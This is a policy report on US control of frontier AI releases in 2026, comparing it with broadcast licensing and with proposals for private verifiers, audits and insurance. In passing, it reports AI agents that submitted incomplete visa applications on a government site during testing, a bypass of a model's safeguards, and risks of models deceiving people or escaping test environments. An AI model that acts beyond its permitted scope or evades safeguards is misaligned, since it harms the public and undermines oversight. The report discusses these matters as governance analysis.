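Keeping AI research secret would be harder to justify than licensing models. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop the New York Times from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a district court did stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information,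 so no higher court ruled on it. If a developer's weights leaked while it was in court over its licence, that case might also end before the judges could decide it.

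## American control over model releases in 2026, compared with broadcast licences

Mark and Scher thought that licensing AI models would probably require a new act of Congress. Congress passed no such act in 2026, but for several weeks that summer the Trump administration decided who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It relied on export controls, requests and a framework that it kept private. American broadcasters hold their licences under a detailed law, and in the same year ABC went to court to stop the government from using the network's licences against it.

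### An order that disclaims licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark measures a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, decides which models are "covered". A model that was poor at hacking but good at biology would presumably not be covered.

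The framework lets a developer ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before any outside partner gets it. The developer and the government then choose those "trusted partners" together.

The order also says that this section doesn't authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have stopped any attempt.

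However, the disclaimer applies only to how to read one section of the order. Another section preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Anthropic switches off two models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had recently launched Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model (Brennan Center, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that an American company then warned senior officials about a way around the safeguards. The workaround reportedly gave users the model's full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them.

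At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter cited two legal bases. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

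Mayer Brown considers this use of both powers novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet without receiving the code isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. Nobody had used a rule about particular countries' spies to require a licence for foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing partly that the letter exceeded the department's authority.

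On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

### OpenAI waits for a green light

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it first gave access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. These details come from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the main critique of the arrangement.

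In mid-July, CNBC reported that the White House had started dictating which organisations got early access to new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. Its story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed sources. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

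The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but had not published it by 13 October. On that date, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

There is good reason to keep some of the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on questions it had seen. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmark classified but publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether they face a review.

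### An accord and a task force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord, which he called "morally binding". According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), the companies promised internal controls on what their models can do, teams to run those controls, cooperation with outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

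The promises were given deadlines on 3 December, when officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also made a weaker promise, that they "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

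Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, so its report is due on 1 February 2027. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups the force will consult, including AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations.

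The Force first told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it at once (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It was responding to an incident in which Anthropic's AI agents, during testing, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. But MeriTalk (2026) reports that the Force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, so a company that ignored the first instruction might not have broken any law.

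The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. It will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI and serve as the department's contact with Clayton's Force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

### Why critics call it a licence

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Critics on the right said much the same. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, says that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed its author's earlier prediction that the order would lead to involuntary preapproval. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The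 Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy (2026) explains how a voluntary scheme can become hard to refuse. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose the first customers, so a company that stays away may lose business to one that takes part. Reddy thinks it unlikely, after what happened to Anthropic, that developers will decline and the framework will become irrelevant.

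The June letter imposed a licence requirement in the ordinary sense, since serving a foreign customer without a licence would have been unlawful. The GPT-5.6 case is less clear because nobody has pointed to a law that OpenAI would have broken by launching on time. Suppose a transport minister shuts one cable car at an hour's notice, then asks a second operator to carry only approved passengers for a while. The second operator is free to refuse, but few would. The request to OpenAI probably worked much like a licence condition, though no developer has tested what happens if it refuses.

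OpenAI also had no published standard it could use to argue its case. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS repeats. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly give one political party a new model before an election, or hold back a model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It offers no evidence that either of these hypothetical cases has happened.

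In a separate dispute, the Defense Department had been trying since February to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Reddy links this to the company's concerns about the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the action against Mythos was retaliation, but the Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

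### The security case for acting fast

The administration says that it protected national security and that the framework is voluntary. Reuters obtained Lutnick's letter, and *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) summarises its reason for the controls as the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Fortune (2026) reports that when the controls ended, Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

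There is a serious argument for stopping a model before holding a hearing. A model that can find unknown flaws in software could do a lot of damage in the weeks before a hearing, and a later ruling couldn't undo what attackers had learned. Anthropic ran the models on systems it controlled, so a stop would work, and the government could lift it later with little permanent harm. Mayer Brown thinks public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gave some factual basis for the fear about foreign intelligence services.

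Anthropic disputes the facts. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the demonstration the company reviewed found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The statement says the bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any faults. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government published no evidence, so an outsider can't tell who was right.

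But the need for speed doesn't explain everything the government did. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Officials may have had good reason to keep those details from the public, but Anthropic would have to repair the safeguards. Urgency also explains the Fable order better than the limits on GPT-5.6. OpenAI hadn't launched it yet, so officials had time to write down what they wanted to check and how long that would take.

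Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants that power set out in a statute with a fair and transparent process. The draft bill it circulated in October would require a judge's approval, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

### What a broadcaster's licence includes

The Communications Act of 1934 governs the licensing of American television stations. A station's licence lasts up to eight years. The FCC, the broadcasting regulator, must renew it if the station has served the public interest and has committed no serious violations and no pattern of smaller abuses. Before refusing, the FCC must give notice and offer a hearing, and the station can appeal a refusal to a court. TechFreedom's *Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026), a filing by a think tank, adds that the FCC can't refuse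 a renewal without fair notice of what the rules require, and that courts apply this requirement more strictly when speech is at risk.

The "public interest" standard is the weak point because it is broad enough for an official to find fault with almost any station. Broadcasters therefore depend more on the procedure than on the standard for protection, and recent events at ABC have tested it.

### The FCC calls in eight licences

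In autumn 2025 Jimmy Kimmel, who hosts a late-night comedy show on ABC, joked about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, suggested that his agency might act against broadcasters. ABC then took the show off the air for several days, without Carr having to open a licence proceeding.

He went further in 2026. That April, Kimmel joked that Melania Trump had "a glow like an expectant widow", and the president called for ABC to fire him. A day later, on 28 April, the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply to renew their licences within a month, as TV Technology's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026) reports. The FCC said it was investigating whether the diversity policies of Disney, ABC's parent company, unlawfully discriminated.

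According to ABC's court complaint (2026), the earliest of the licences to expire, in Durham, North Carolina, had two and a half years left, and the one in Philadelphia had more than five. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press said that the FCC hadn't demanded an early renewal in over fifty years, and had never done so for all the stations that a national network owned. After the FCC opened the reviews, a coalition of conservative groups petitioned it to refuse the renewals because of alleged bias.

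ABC applied for licence renewals under protest in May and sued on 18 August. The FCC told the judge that an injunction "would only hobble" its discrimination investigation (MediaPost, *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*). Carr also argued that ABC had sued in the wrong court at the wrong time, because the FCC hadn't yet decided anything about the renewals (Hearn 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*).

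On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan ordered the FCC to stop the early reviews while the case continues. She found that ABC would probably prove the reviews were retaliation for its speech, and she didn't find the FCC's explanation credible. *Federal Judge Blocks FCC's Order to Review Disney-Owned ABC Licenses Early* (Ace, 2026) reports that she counted eleven occasions in two years on which Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences. She also found that ABC didn't have to wait for a decision, because losing the licences would threaten its existence and the review alone could frighten a broadcaster of ordinary firmness.

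### What the procedure prevented

The stations stayed on the air throughout the dispute, whereas Fable's users lost access on the day the letter arrived. The usual renewal timetable also helped people see how odd the FCC's order was. A developer that suspected retaliation under the unpublished AI framework would find it much harder to show that officials had treated it differently from others.

But the pressure worked despite the procedure. Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses* describes two editorial decisions that the judge linked to the threat: ABC livestreamed a presidential address in July, and it put Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate, on YouTube instead of television. ABC made these decisions months before any hearing, and winning in court didn't undo them.

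The injunction is also narrow. ABC asked the judge to forbid every formal or informal threat meant to change its editorial choices, but she thought that wording too vague, according to Holmes's *Judge Deals Blow to FCC’s Push for Early Renewal*. The FCC can continue its other investigations. Carr promises an appeal and says his agency is moving against broadcasters on "dozens of different fronts", according to TV Technology's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*.

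Court review would have been too slow for Anthropic. ABC waited 99 days from its complaint to the injunction, more than five times as long as the Fable order lasted. Everyone also agrees that a television programme is speech, which gave ABC an advantage that a developer might not have. An AI law would therefore need much faster deadlines than broadcasting has. For example, it could let officials stop a model at once but make the order lapse within days unless they gave the developer written reasons and persuaded a judge.

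### Who does the five jobs

By December 2026 the American arrangement divided the jobs roughly like this:

| Job | Who does it | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting | Administration officials, model by model, with the NSA's director deciding which models are covered | Requests to developers, with export controls in the background |
| Vouching | Nobody yet, though each signatory is due to hire an external auditor by 31 December | The voluntary accord |
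| Supervising | The companies' own teams and board committees, while the Force asks for reports of incidents | The accord and the Force's instruction |
| Stopping | The Commerce Department | A novel reading of export law |
| Paying | Whoever a court finds liable | Ordinary liability law |

The power to stop a model comes from export law, so it covers what foreigners may use. Americans lost Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. A developer that checked nationality could have kept its American customers. The letter also wouldn't have prevented American staff from using the models inside the company or training a more powerful successor.

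Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor to vouch for it, much as companies in Hong Kong hired the banks that sponsored their listings. The accord doesn't give the auditor power to hold back a model, and a company that dislikes a report could look for another auditor the next year. A self-regulatory body, which some have proposed for AI, might make switching harder.

Clayton's Force has to keep America ahead in AI and also recommend how to oversee it. Congress separated the equivalent duties for nuclear power in 1974. If the Force recommends mandatory incident reports, Congress will probably need to pass a law. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have already promised investigations of AI companies and the FCC.

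## Private bodies that would check AI developers under public oversight

Under the White House accord of September 2026, each AI company hires its own outside auditor, and a committee of its own board decides how to respond to the auditor's reports. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Several proposals would keep the private experts but put them under a public authority. Some would create one industry body for all frontier developers, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Others would have the state license several verifiers and let them compete for developers' business.

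### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation of brokers that writes and enforces rules for brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervises it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes such bodies as having compulsory membership, industry funding, and a public agency that can direct or veto their actions. Congress has used the same design for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

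If three friends open a small brokerage, they have to join FINRA, pay its fees and follow its rules, which have the force of law because the SEC has approved them. If FINRA's examiners find that the friends have been overcharging customers, FINRA can investigate, hold a hearing and fine them. It can also expel them, which for most brokers means going out of business. The friends can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, though it rarely does.

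FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor can't have a significant business relationship with any member.

The SEC was once much less involved, according to a Cato Institute essay by Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. Self-regulation left too many gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve rules, change them and review punishments. Membership of FINRA's predecessor became compulsory only in 1983, according to *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece that cautiously supports a version for AI.

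FINRA has critics on both sides. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren thinks it favours the brokers who fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says some large firms find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky brokers as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG, a consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits, thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG may not be impartial about brokers, but it is still surprising that FINRA labelled none.

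Other critics object to a private body having this power at all. InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* (2026) reports that some members of Congress questioned in March 2026 whether FINRA has a right to exist. The witnesses at one hearing that month mostly wanted it to stay independent but with closer SEC oversight, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026).

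### What Demis Hassabis proposed

The best-known plan for such a body in AI comes from *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. He proposes a standards body that the federal government would oversee and the industry would mostly fund. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community.

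The body would first set a series of tests. Any model that scored above the thresholds on these tests would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer published the weights. The tests could identify a small but capable model that a count of computing operations might miss. Models below the thresholds, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

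At first, developers would volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test how well the models could carry out cyber attacks and help with biological weapons, and look for signs that they deceive people or try to get round their safeguards. It would work with government laboratories on national security matters. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

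Developers would help design the early tests, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis proposes updating the tests perhaps every quarter. He also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough, though he doesn't explain who would decide that or what would happen to a developer that refused.

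The compulsory version of this scheme is a product approval that applies only at release, so it would not cover a model's earlier use inside the company. Hassabis wants developers to adopt good practices in security, staff vetting and safety research, but he writes only of encouraging them. Thomas would go further and require models to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own staff used them.

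According to Kahn, Hassabis's rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called his plan thoughtful, and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary participation but said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards. The analyst Carmi Levy called the plan a self-serving roadmap for an industry that wants to keep racing.

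FINRA's history gives some support to Bengio's point. Its predecessor dates from the 1930s, and membership didn't become compulsory for more than forty years. AI developers might move faster, but a plan in which formal rules "could quickly follow" doesn't commit anyone to a date.

### The administration's version stalls

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints the story, describes an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The officials behind the plan hoped to satisfy both banks worried about cyber attacks and developers tired of improvised restrictions like those on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The president hadn't yet reviewed the plan, and Bloomberg's unnamed sources couldn't say how the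 regulator would be funded or what role the SEC would have.

The administration also circulated a draft executive order to create such a body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the order stalled. Even with an order, Thomas argues, Congress would have to pass a law to make developers join, give the rules legal force and exempt the members from competition law. In the meantime, he thinks the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for steering industry in emergencies, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the agreed standards.

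### What FINRA never had to deal with

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy raise five design questions in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Two of the three previously held senior AI posts in government.

They worry first that a body funded by developers might not be independent. They compare it to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Giving public governors a majority helps, but those governors can acquire interests of their own over time.

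Secrecy is another problem, because a test of a frontier model, unlike a FINRA examination, might reveal something that matters to national security, such as a new way to attack a power grid. A body with early access to every developer's models would be an obvious target for spies. If intelligence agencies took control of it to protect it, the public would learn little about what it did, but if it avoided secret work, dangerous abilities might go untested.

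Foreign governments may not trust an American body that American companies pay for. The public may not trust it either if it tests only for the dangers that companies and security agencies care about and ignores risks to jobs and privacy.

The fourth question is how these bodies would get access to models and staff to test them. Developers currently decide for each release whether outsiders can test a model, and require those testers to sign confidentiality agreements. Most of the people who know how to run the tests already work for developers. Thomas suggests paying engineers about $1 million a year, well above ordinary civil service pay. At that rate, a staff of 200 would cost at least $200 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of training frontier models.

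Nobody has settled how to measure what a model can do. Models soon reach the top score on a test, results contain errors that testers don't report, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model.

To protect the standards, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would not let AI companies fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment that every evaluator could use. This split is sensible because a developer gains much more from softening a standard than from buying a cheaper test computer.

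### Who would sit on the board

FINRA depends little on any one broker's fees because it has more than 3,200 other member firms. An AI body might have only seven members, each paying a seventh of its costs if they split them equally. With compulsory membership, the body couldn't lose members by being strict, whereas a bank that sponsors listings can lose clients that way, but the members could still try to control the body from inside.

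Thomas proposes the most detailed safeguards. Members would elect the industry governors instead of each having a seat, and independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A majority of each group would have to approve any candidate for the board, and the supervising agency could veto the successful candidate.

If a board had nine independent governors and seven from industry, a candidate would need five votes from the first group and four from the second. This would keep out anyone the industry finds ignorant or hostile, which is Thomas's aim, but it would also let four industry governors block a critic whom all nine independent governors want. With so few developers, four votes would not be hard to gather. It would be safer to give industry a say over its own governors and only consult it about the others.

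The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, and they would pass it on to their customers. This would spread the cost beyond frontier developers and make it harder for one of them to threaten the budget. The levy would work less well for Google, which both develops models and sells computing power.

Thomas would also let a supervising agency require the body to produce a rule by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body's answer was inadequate. He prefers this to the arrangement for the electricity grid, where the federal regulator can demand a standard but can't punish a poor response. Developers would appoint safety officers licensed by the body, and the officers would keep their licences if they changed employers. Like a reactor operator, an officer could lose that licence, and so would have a reason to refuse to sign.

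Thomas argues that the body should be private because Congress has repeatedly given private bodies the salaries, industry money and speed that it has never given a public agency, though he concedes that in theory it could. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want a new expert agency because they think rules for a few frontier developers would leave older problems with data, competition and cloud computing untouched. They may be right about those problems, but a broad new agency would take longer to set up.

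### How much public power a private body can have

Thomas's other reason for a private body is that the president could not remove its board members. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and dismissed a nuclear regulator in 2025.

Courts may object to the same feature. Frazier explains that Congress can let private people help a public authority exercise coercive power, but the authority must keep the final say. When FINRA sought to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably couldn't do so before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

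Blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions, so an AI body would need at least as much supervision. Frazier worries that close government supervision would defeat the purpose of using a private body, because it would bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that the body was created to avoid. With too little supervision, though, the body would exercise public power without answering to the public. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) carries the abstract of his longer paper, which calls the case for using private experts serious but incomplete.

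He would therefore divide the work among several private bodies, each specialising in one danger and answering to the department that already deals with it, such as the health department for biological risks. The bodies could write tests, run them and issue provisional certificates. A federal agency would either make any decision to compel disclosure, impose penalties or keep a developer out of the market, or promptly review it before it took effect. Congress would set deadlines and decide in advance whether a developer could release a model with temporary safeguards while it appealed.

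If a testing body found that a new model could write working attacks on hospital computers, under Frazier's plan it would recommend a halt, which would take effect only after a federal official confirmed it. Confirmation could take an hour if the official had authority to act at once, or weeks if the agency needed a full report. The deadline for confirmation would matter more than whether the testing body was public or private.

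The division also leaves some dangers that no body is clearly responsible for. A model that escapes from its test environment, for example, is not mainly a health problem and may not be an ordinary cyber attack. Frazier assigns the general thresholds and minimum tests to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, which could perhaps cover such dangers too. Developers would also look for the most lenient body, a risk he acknowledges.

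### Letting verifiers compete

The other family of proposals starts from competition. Under legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", as LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises them, developers must buy oversight from private regulators, which the government licenses and holds to its safety standards. Dean Ball's "private governance" makes the oversight optional. A developer that chooses it must show a private body that it takes more than ordinary care, and in return is protected from lawsuits over what users do with its models. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's idea into model legislation.

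In the cable car example, a legislature that knows little about cables could require only that serious accidents stay below one in ten million rides. One licensed verifier might then require monthly inspections, and another might require electronic sensors on every strand. If sensors work better and cost less, the second verifier wins customers and the first has to improve, without the legislature needing to know about sensors.

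Supporters say private checks under public oversight suit AI because legislators understand the technology less well than developers do, and fixed rules go out of date. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard are three separate organisations.

Competition between verifiers rewards safety only if the government can tell good verifiers from bad ones. Cable cars carry so many people that accidents soon reveal a poor inspector. But suppose a good AI verifier's clients cause a catastrophe on average once in 1,000 company-years, and a bad verifier's clients once in 100. If each verifier has five clients for two years, or ten company-years, the chance of a clean record is about 99 per cent (0.999^10) for the good verifier and about 90 per cent (0.99^10) for the bad one. The government would probably see two clean records,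 and the bad verifier might charge less.

The government would need other evidence of how well verifiers do their work. Frazier suggests having verifiers audit one another and publishing measures of their performance. An official could also plant a known fault in a test model and see which verifiers find it. These checks require the government to have the expertise that private verifiers were supposed to supply, though it would need far fewer experts than if it examined every developer itself.

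### What California enacted

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that put part of this into practice. They cover audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that companies need to comply with California's laws, including a 2025 law on safety plans and incident reports. No AI developer has to get an audit to do business in the state, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* makes clear, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

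Assembly Bill 1405 regulates the auditors. By 1 January 2029 the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a register, and after that nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit unless they are on it. An auditor tells the agency which laws it audits against, what qualifications it has and what procedures it follows. It must keep its reports for ten years. It can't evaluate its own earlier work, or use someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months.

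Senate Bill 813 adds a higher, voluntary grade, the independent verification organisation. According to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, these organisations need suitable expertise and will assess AI systems and models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Connecticut is trying something similar. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers in a pilot lasting several years.

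| | Auditors on California's register | California's verification organisations | Verifiers in Connecticut's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recognises the checker | The Government Operations Agency | The state, under criteria in the law | The consumer-protection department |
| Who pays | Presumably the company under audit | Usually the developer | Usually the developer |
| What the checker can do | Examine controls, report findings and recommend repairs | Assess systems and models as well | Certify developers |
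| What the developer gains | An audit can help to limit its liability | The same, from a checker with the state's approval | Help in court, though not complete protection |

The checker cannot stop a model. A developer can ignore the findings unless the fault breaks another law or hurts the developer in a lawsuit. An earlier version of SB 813 offered developers a shield from liability if they met a private body's standards.

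*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom's opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, describes a more ambitious form of verification, which would test the product itself, as a crash test does, rather than check whether a developer kept its commitments. California's definition of an audit is closer to a check on commitments, so an auditor could approve a company's procedures without learning much about its newest model.

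OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would set its own audit standards while national and international ones were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier developers' offices and of a "kill switch" that the government could check. A verifier who worked there every day could see decisions that an annual visitor would miss, but after a few years alongside the staff, they might find it harder to fail the developer.

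### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act sets up a public oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. The office doesn't have to compete with other verifiers for developers' business. The regulator is used to examining powerful companies, though its experience in banking is far removed from AI risks such as biological weapons. The act mainly gives the state information, including reports of safety incidents.

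The Fathom piece groups New York's law with Illinois's SB 315 and California's 2025 law. All three make developers publish safety frameworks and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. Fathom complains that disclosure leaves developers to assess themselves. Fathom has an interest in promoting the alternative, but its complaint is fair for published safety plans, because readers can't see whether anyone follows them. The complaint applies less to incident reports, which give officials something to investigate.

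### Making insurers pay for bad judgement

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organisation, objects that under most of these laws and bills, developers would choose and pay the people who certify them. Verifiers can then compete for clients by being lenient. LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer judging the risk has its own money at stake.

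Suppose a developer wants an insurance policy that pays up to $500 million, and the chance of a claim for the full amount is 3 per cent a year without a certain safeguard and 1 per cent with it. The insurer's expected cost is then $15 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million with it. If the premium follows the risk, the developer saves $10 million a year in premiums by adding the safeguard. An insurer that charged everyone the lower premium without checking would lose an average of $10 million a year on each client without the safeguard, whereas a verifier that didn't check would still keep its fee.

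LawAI also argues, in a separate article, that an insurer with several AI developers as clients might pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. It compares this insurer to one that covers a whole street against fire. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours. The owner doesn't profit from that and so spends too little, but the street's insurer profits from all of the protection.

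The most immediate objection is that insurers don't want the business. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes the spread of standard clauses that exclude AI from ordinary policies. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and those records hardly exist for AI. CSIS proposes a national incident database, which would help with common accidents but can't provide loss records for catastrophes that haven't happened.

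The insurer also cares only about losses it might have to pay. If the developer in the example caused $50 billion of harm, its insurer would pay at most $500 million, or 1 per cent, so it would treat the disaster as no worse than one a hundredth as large. The insurer would have little reason to prevent harm that no court could trace to the developer. Compulsory insurance would probably work best for frequent, moderate harm, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' computers.

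CSIS wants Congress to prepare to cover the largest losses, as it has for nuclear accidents. This could bring insurers back, but they would then have even less reason to worry about catastrophes. CSIS also proposes licensing independent verifiers, and insurance and verification could be combined. An insurer that didn't understand AI could hire a verifier to inspect its client. The verifier would then work for a company that wanted to know about problems, which removes much of LawAI's objection.

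Developers could also insure one another. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes making each one partly responsible for the others' catastrophic failures, which would give them a reason to watch their rivals and share safety techniques. Many of the largest American law firms already belong to mutual insurers. AI developers can also recognise a careless training run better than any outside insurer. But they use similar methods, so one mistake could harm several of them at once and empty the shared fund. Rivals that meet to discuss risks can also agree on prices or release dates. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats competition law as the main legal limit on self-regulation and recommends carefully restricting what members share.

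### Which of these bodies would be sponsors

In this report, a sponsor is a body whose backing a developer must have. California's auditors and verification organisations count only as inspectors, because a developer can operate without their backing. Some verifiers also certify developers, which may help a developer in court, but this certification is optional. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would come close to making certification compulsory for the largest developers. If a law did make it compulsory, a verifier could become a professional sponsor, like a bank that signs for a company's listing.

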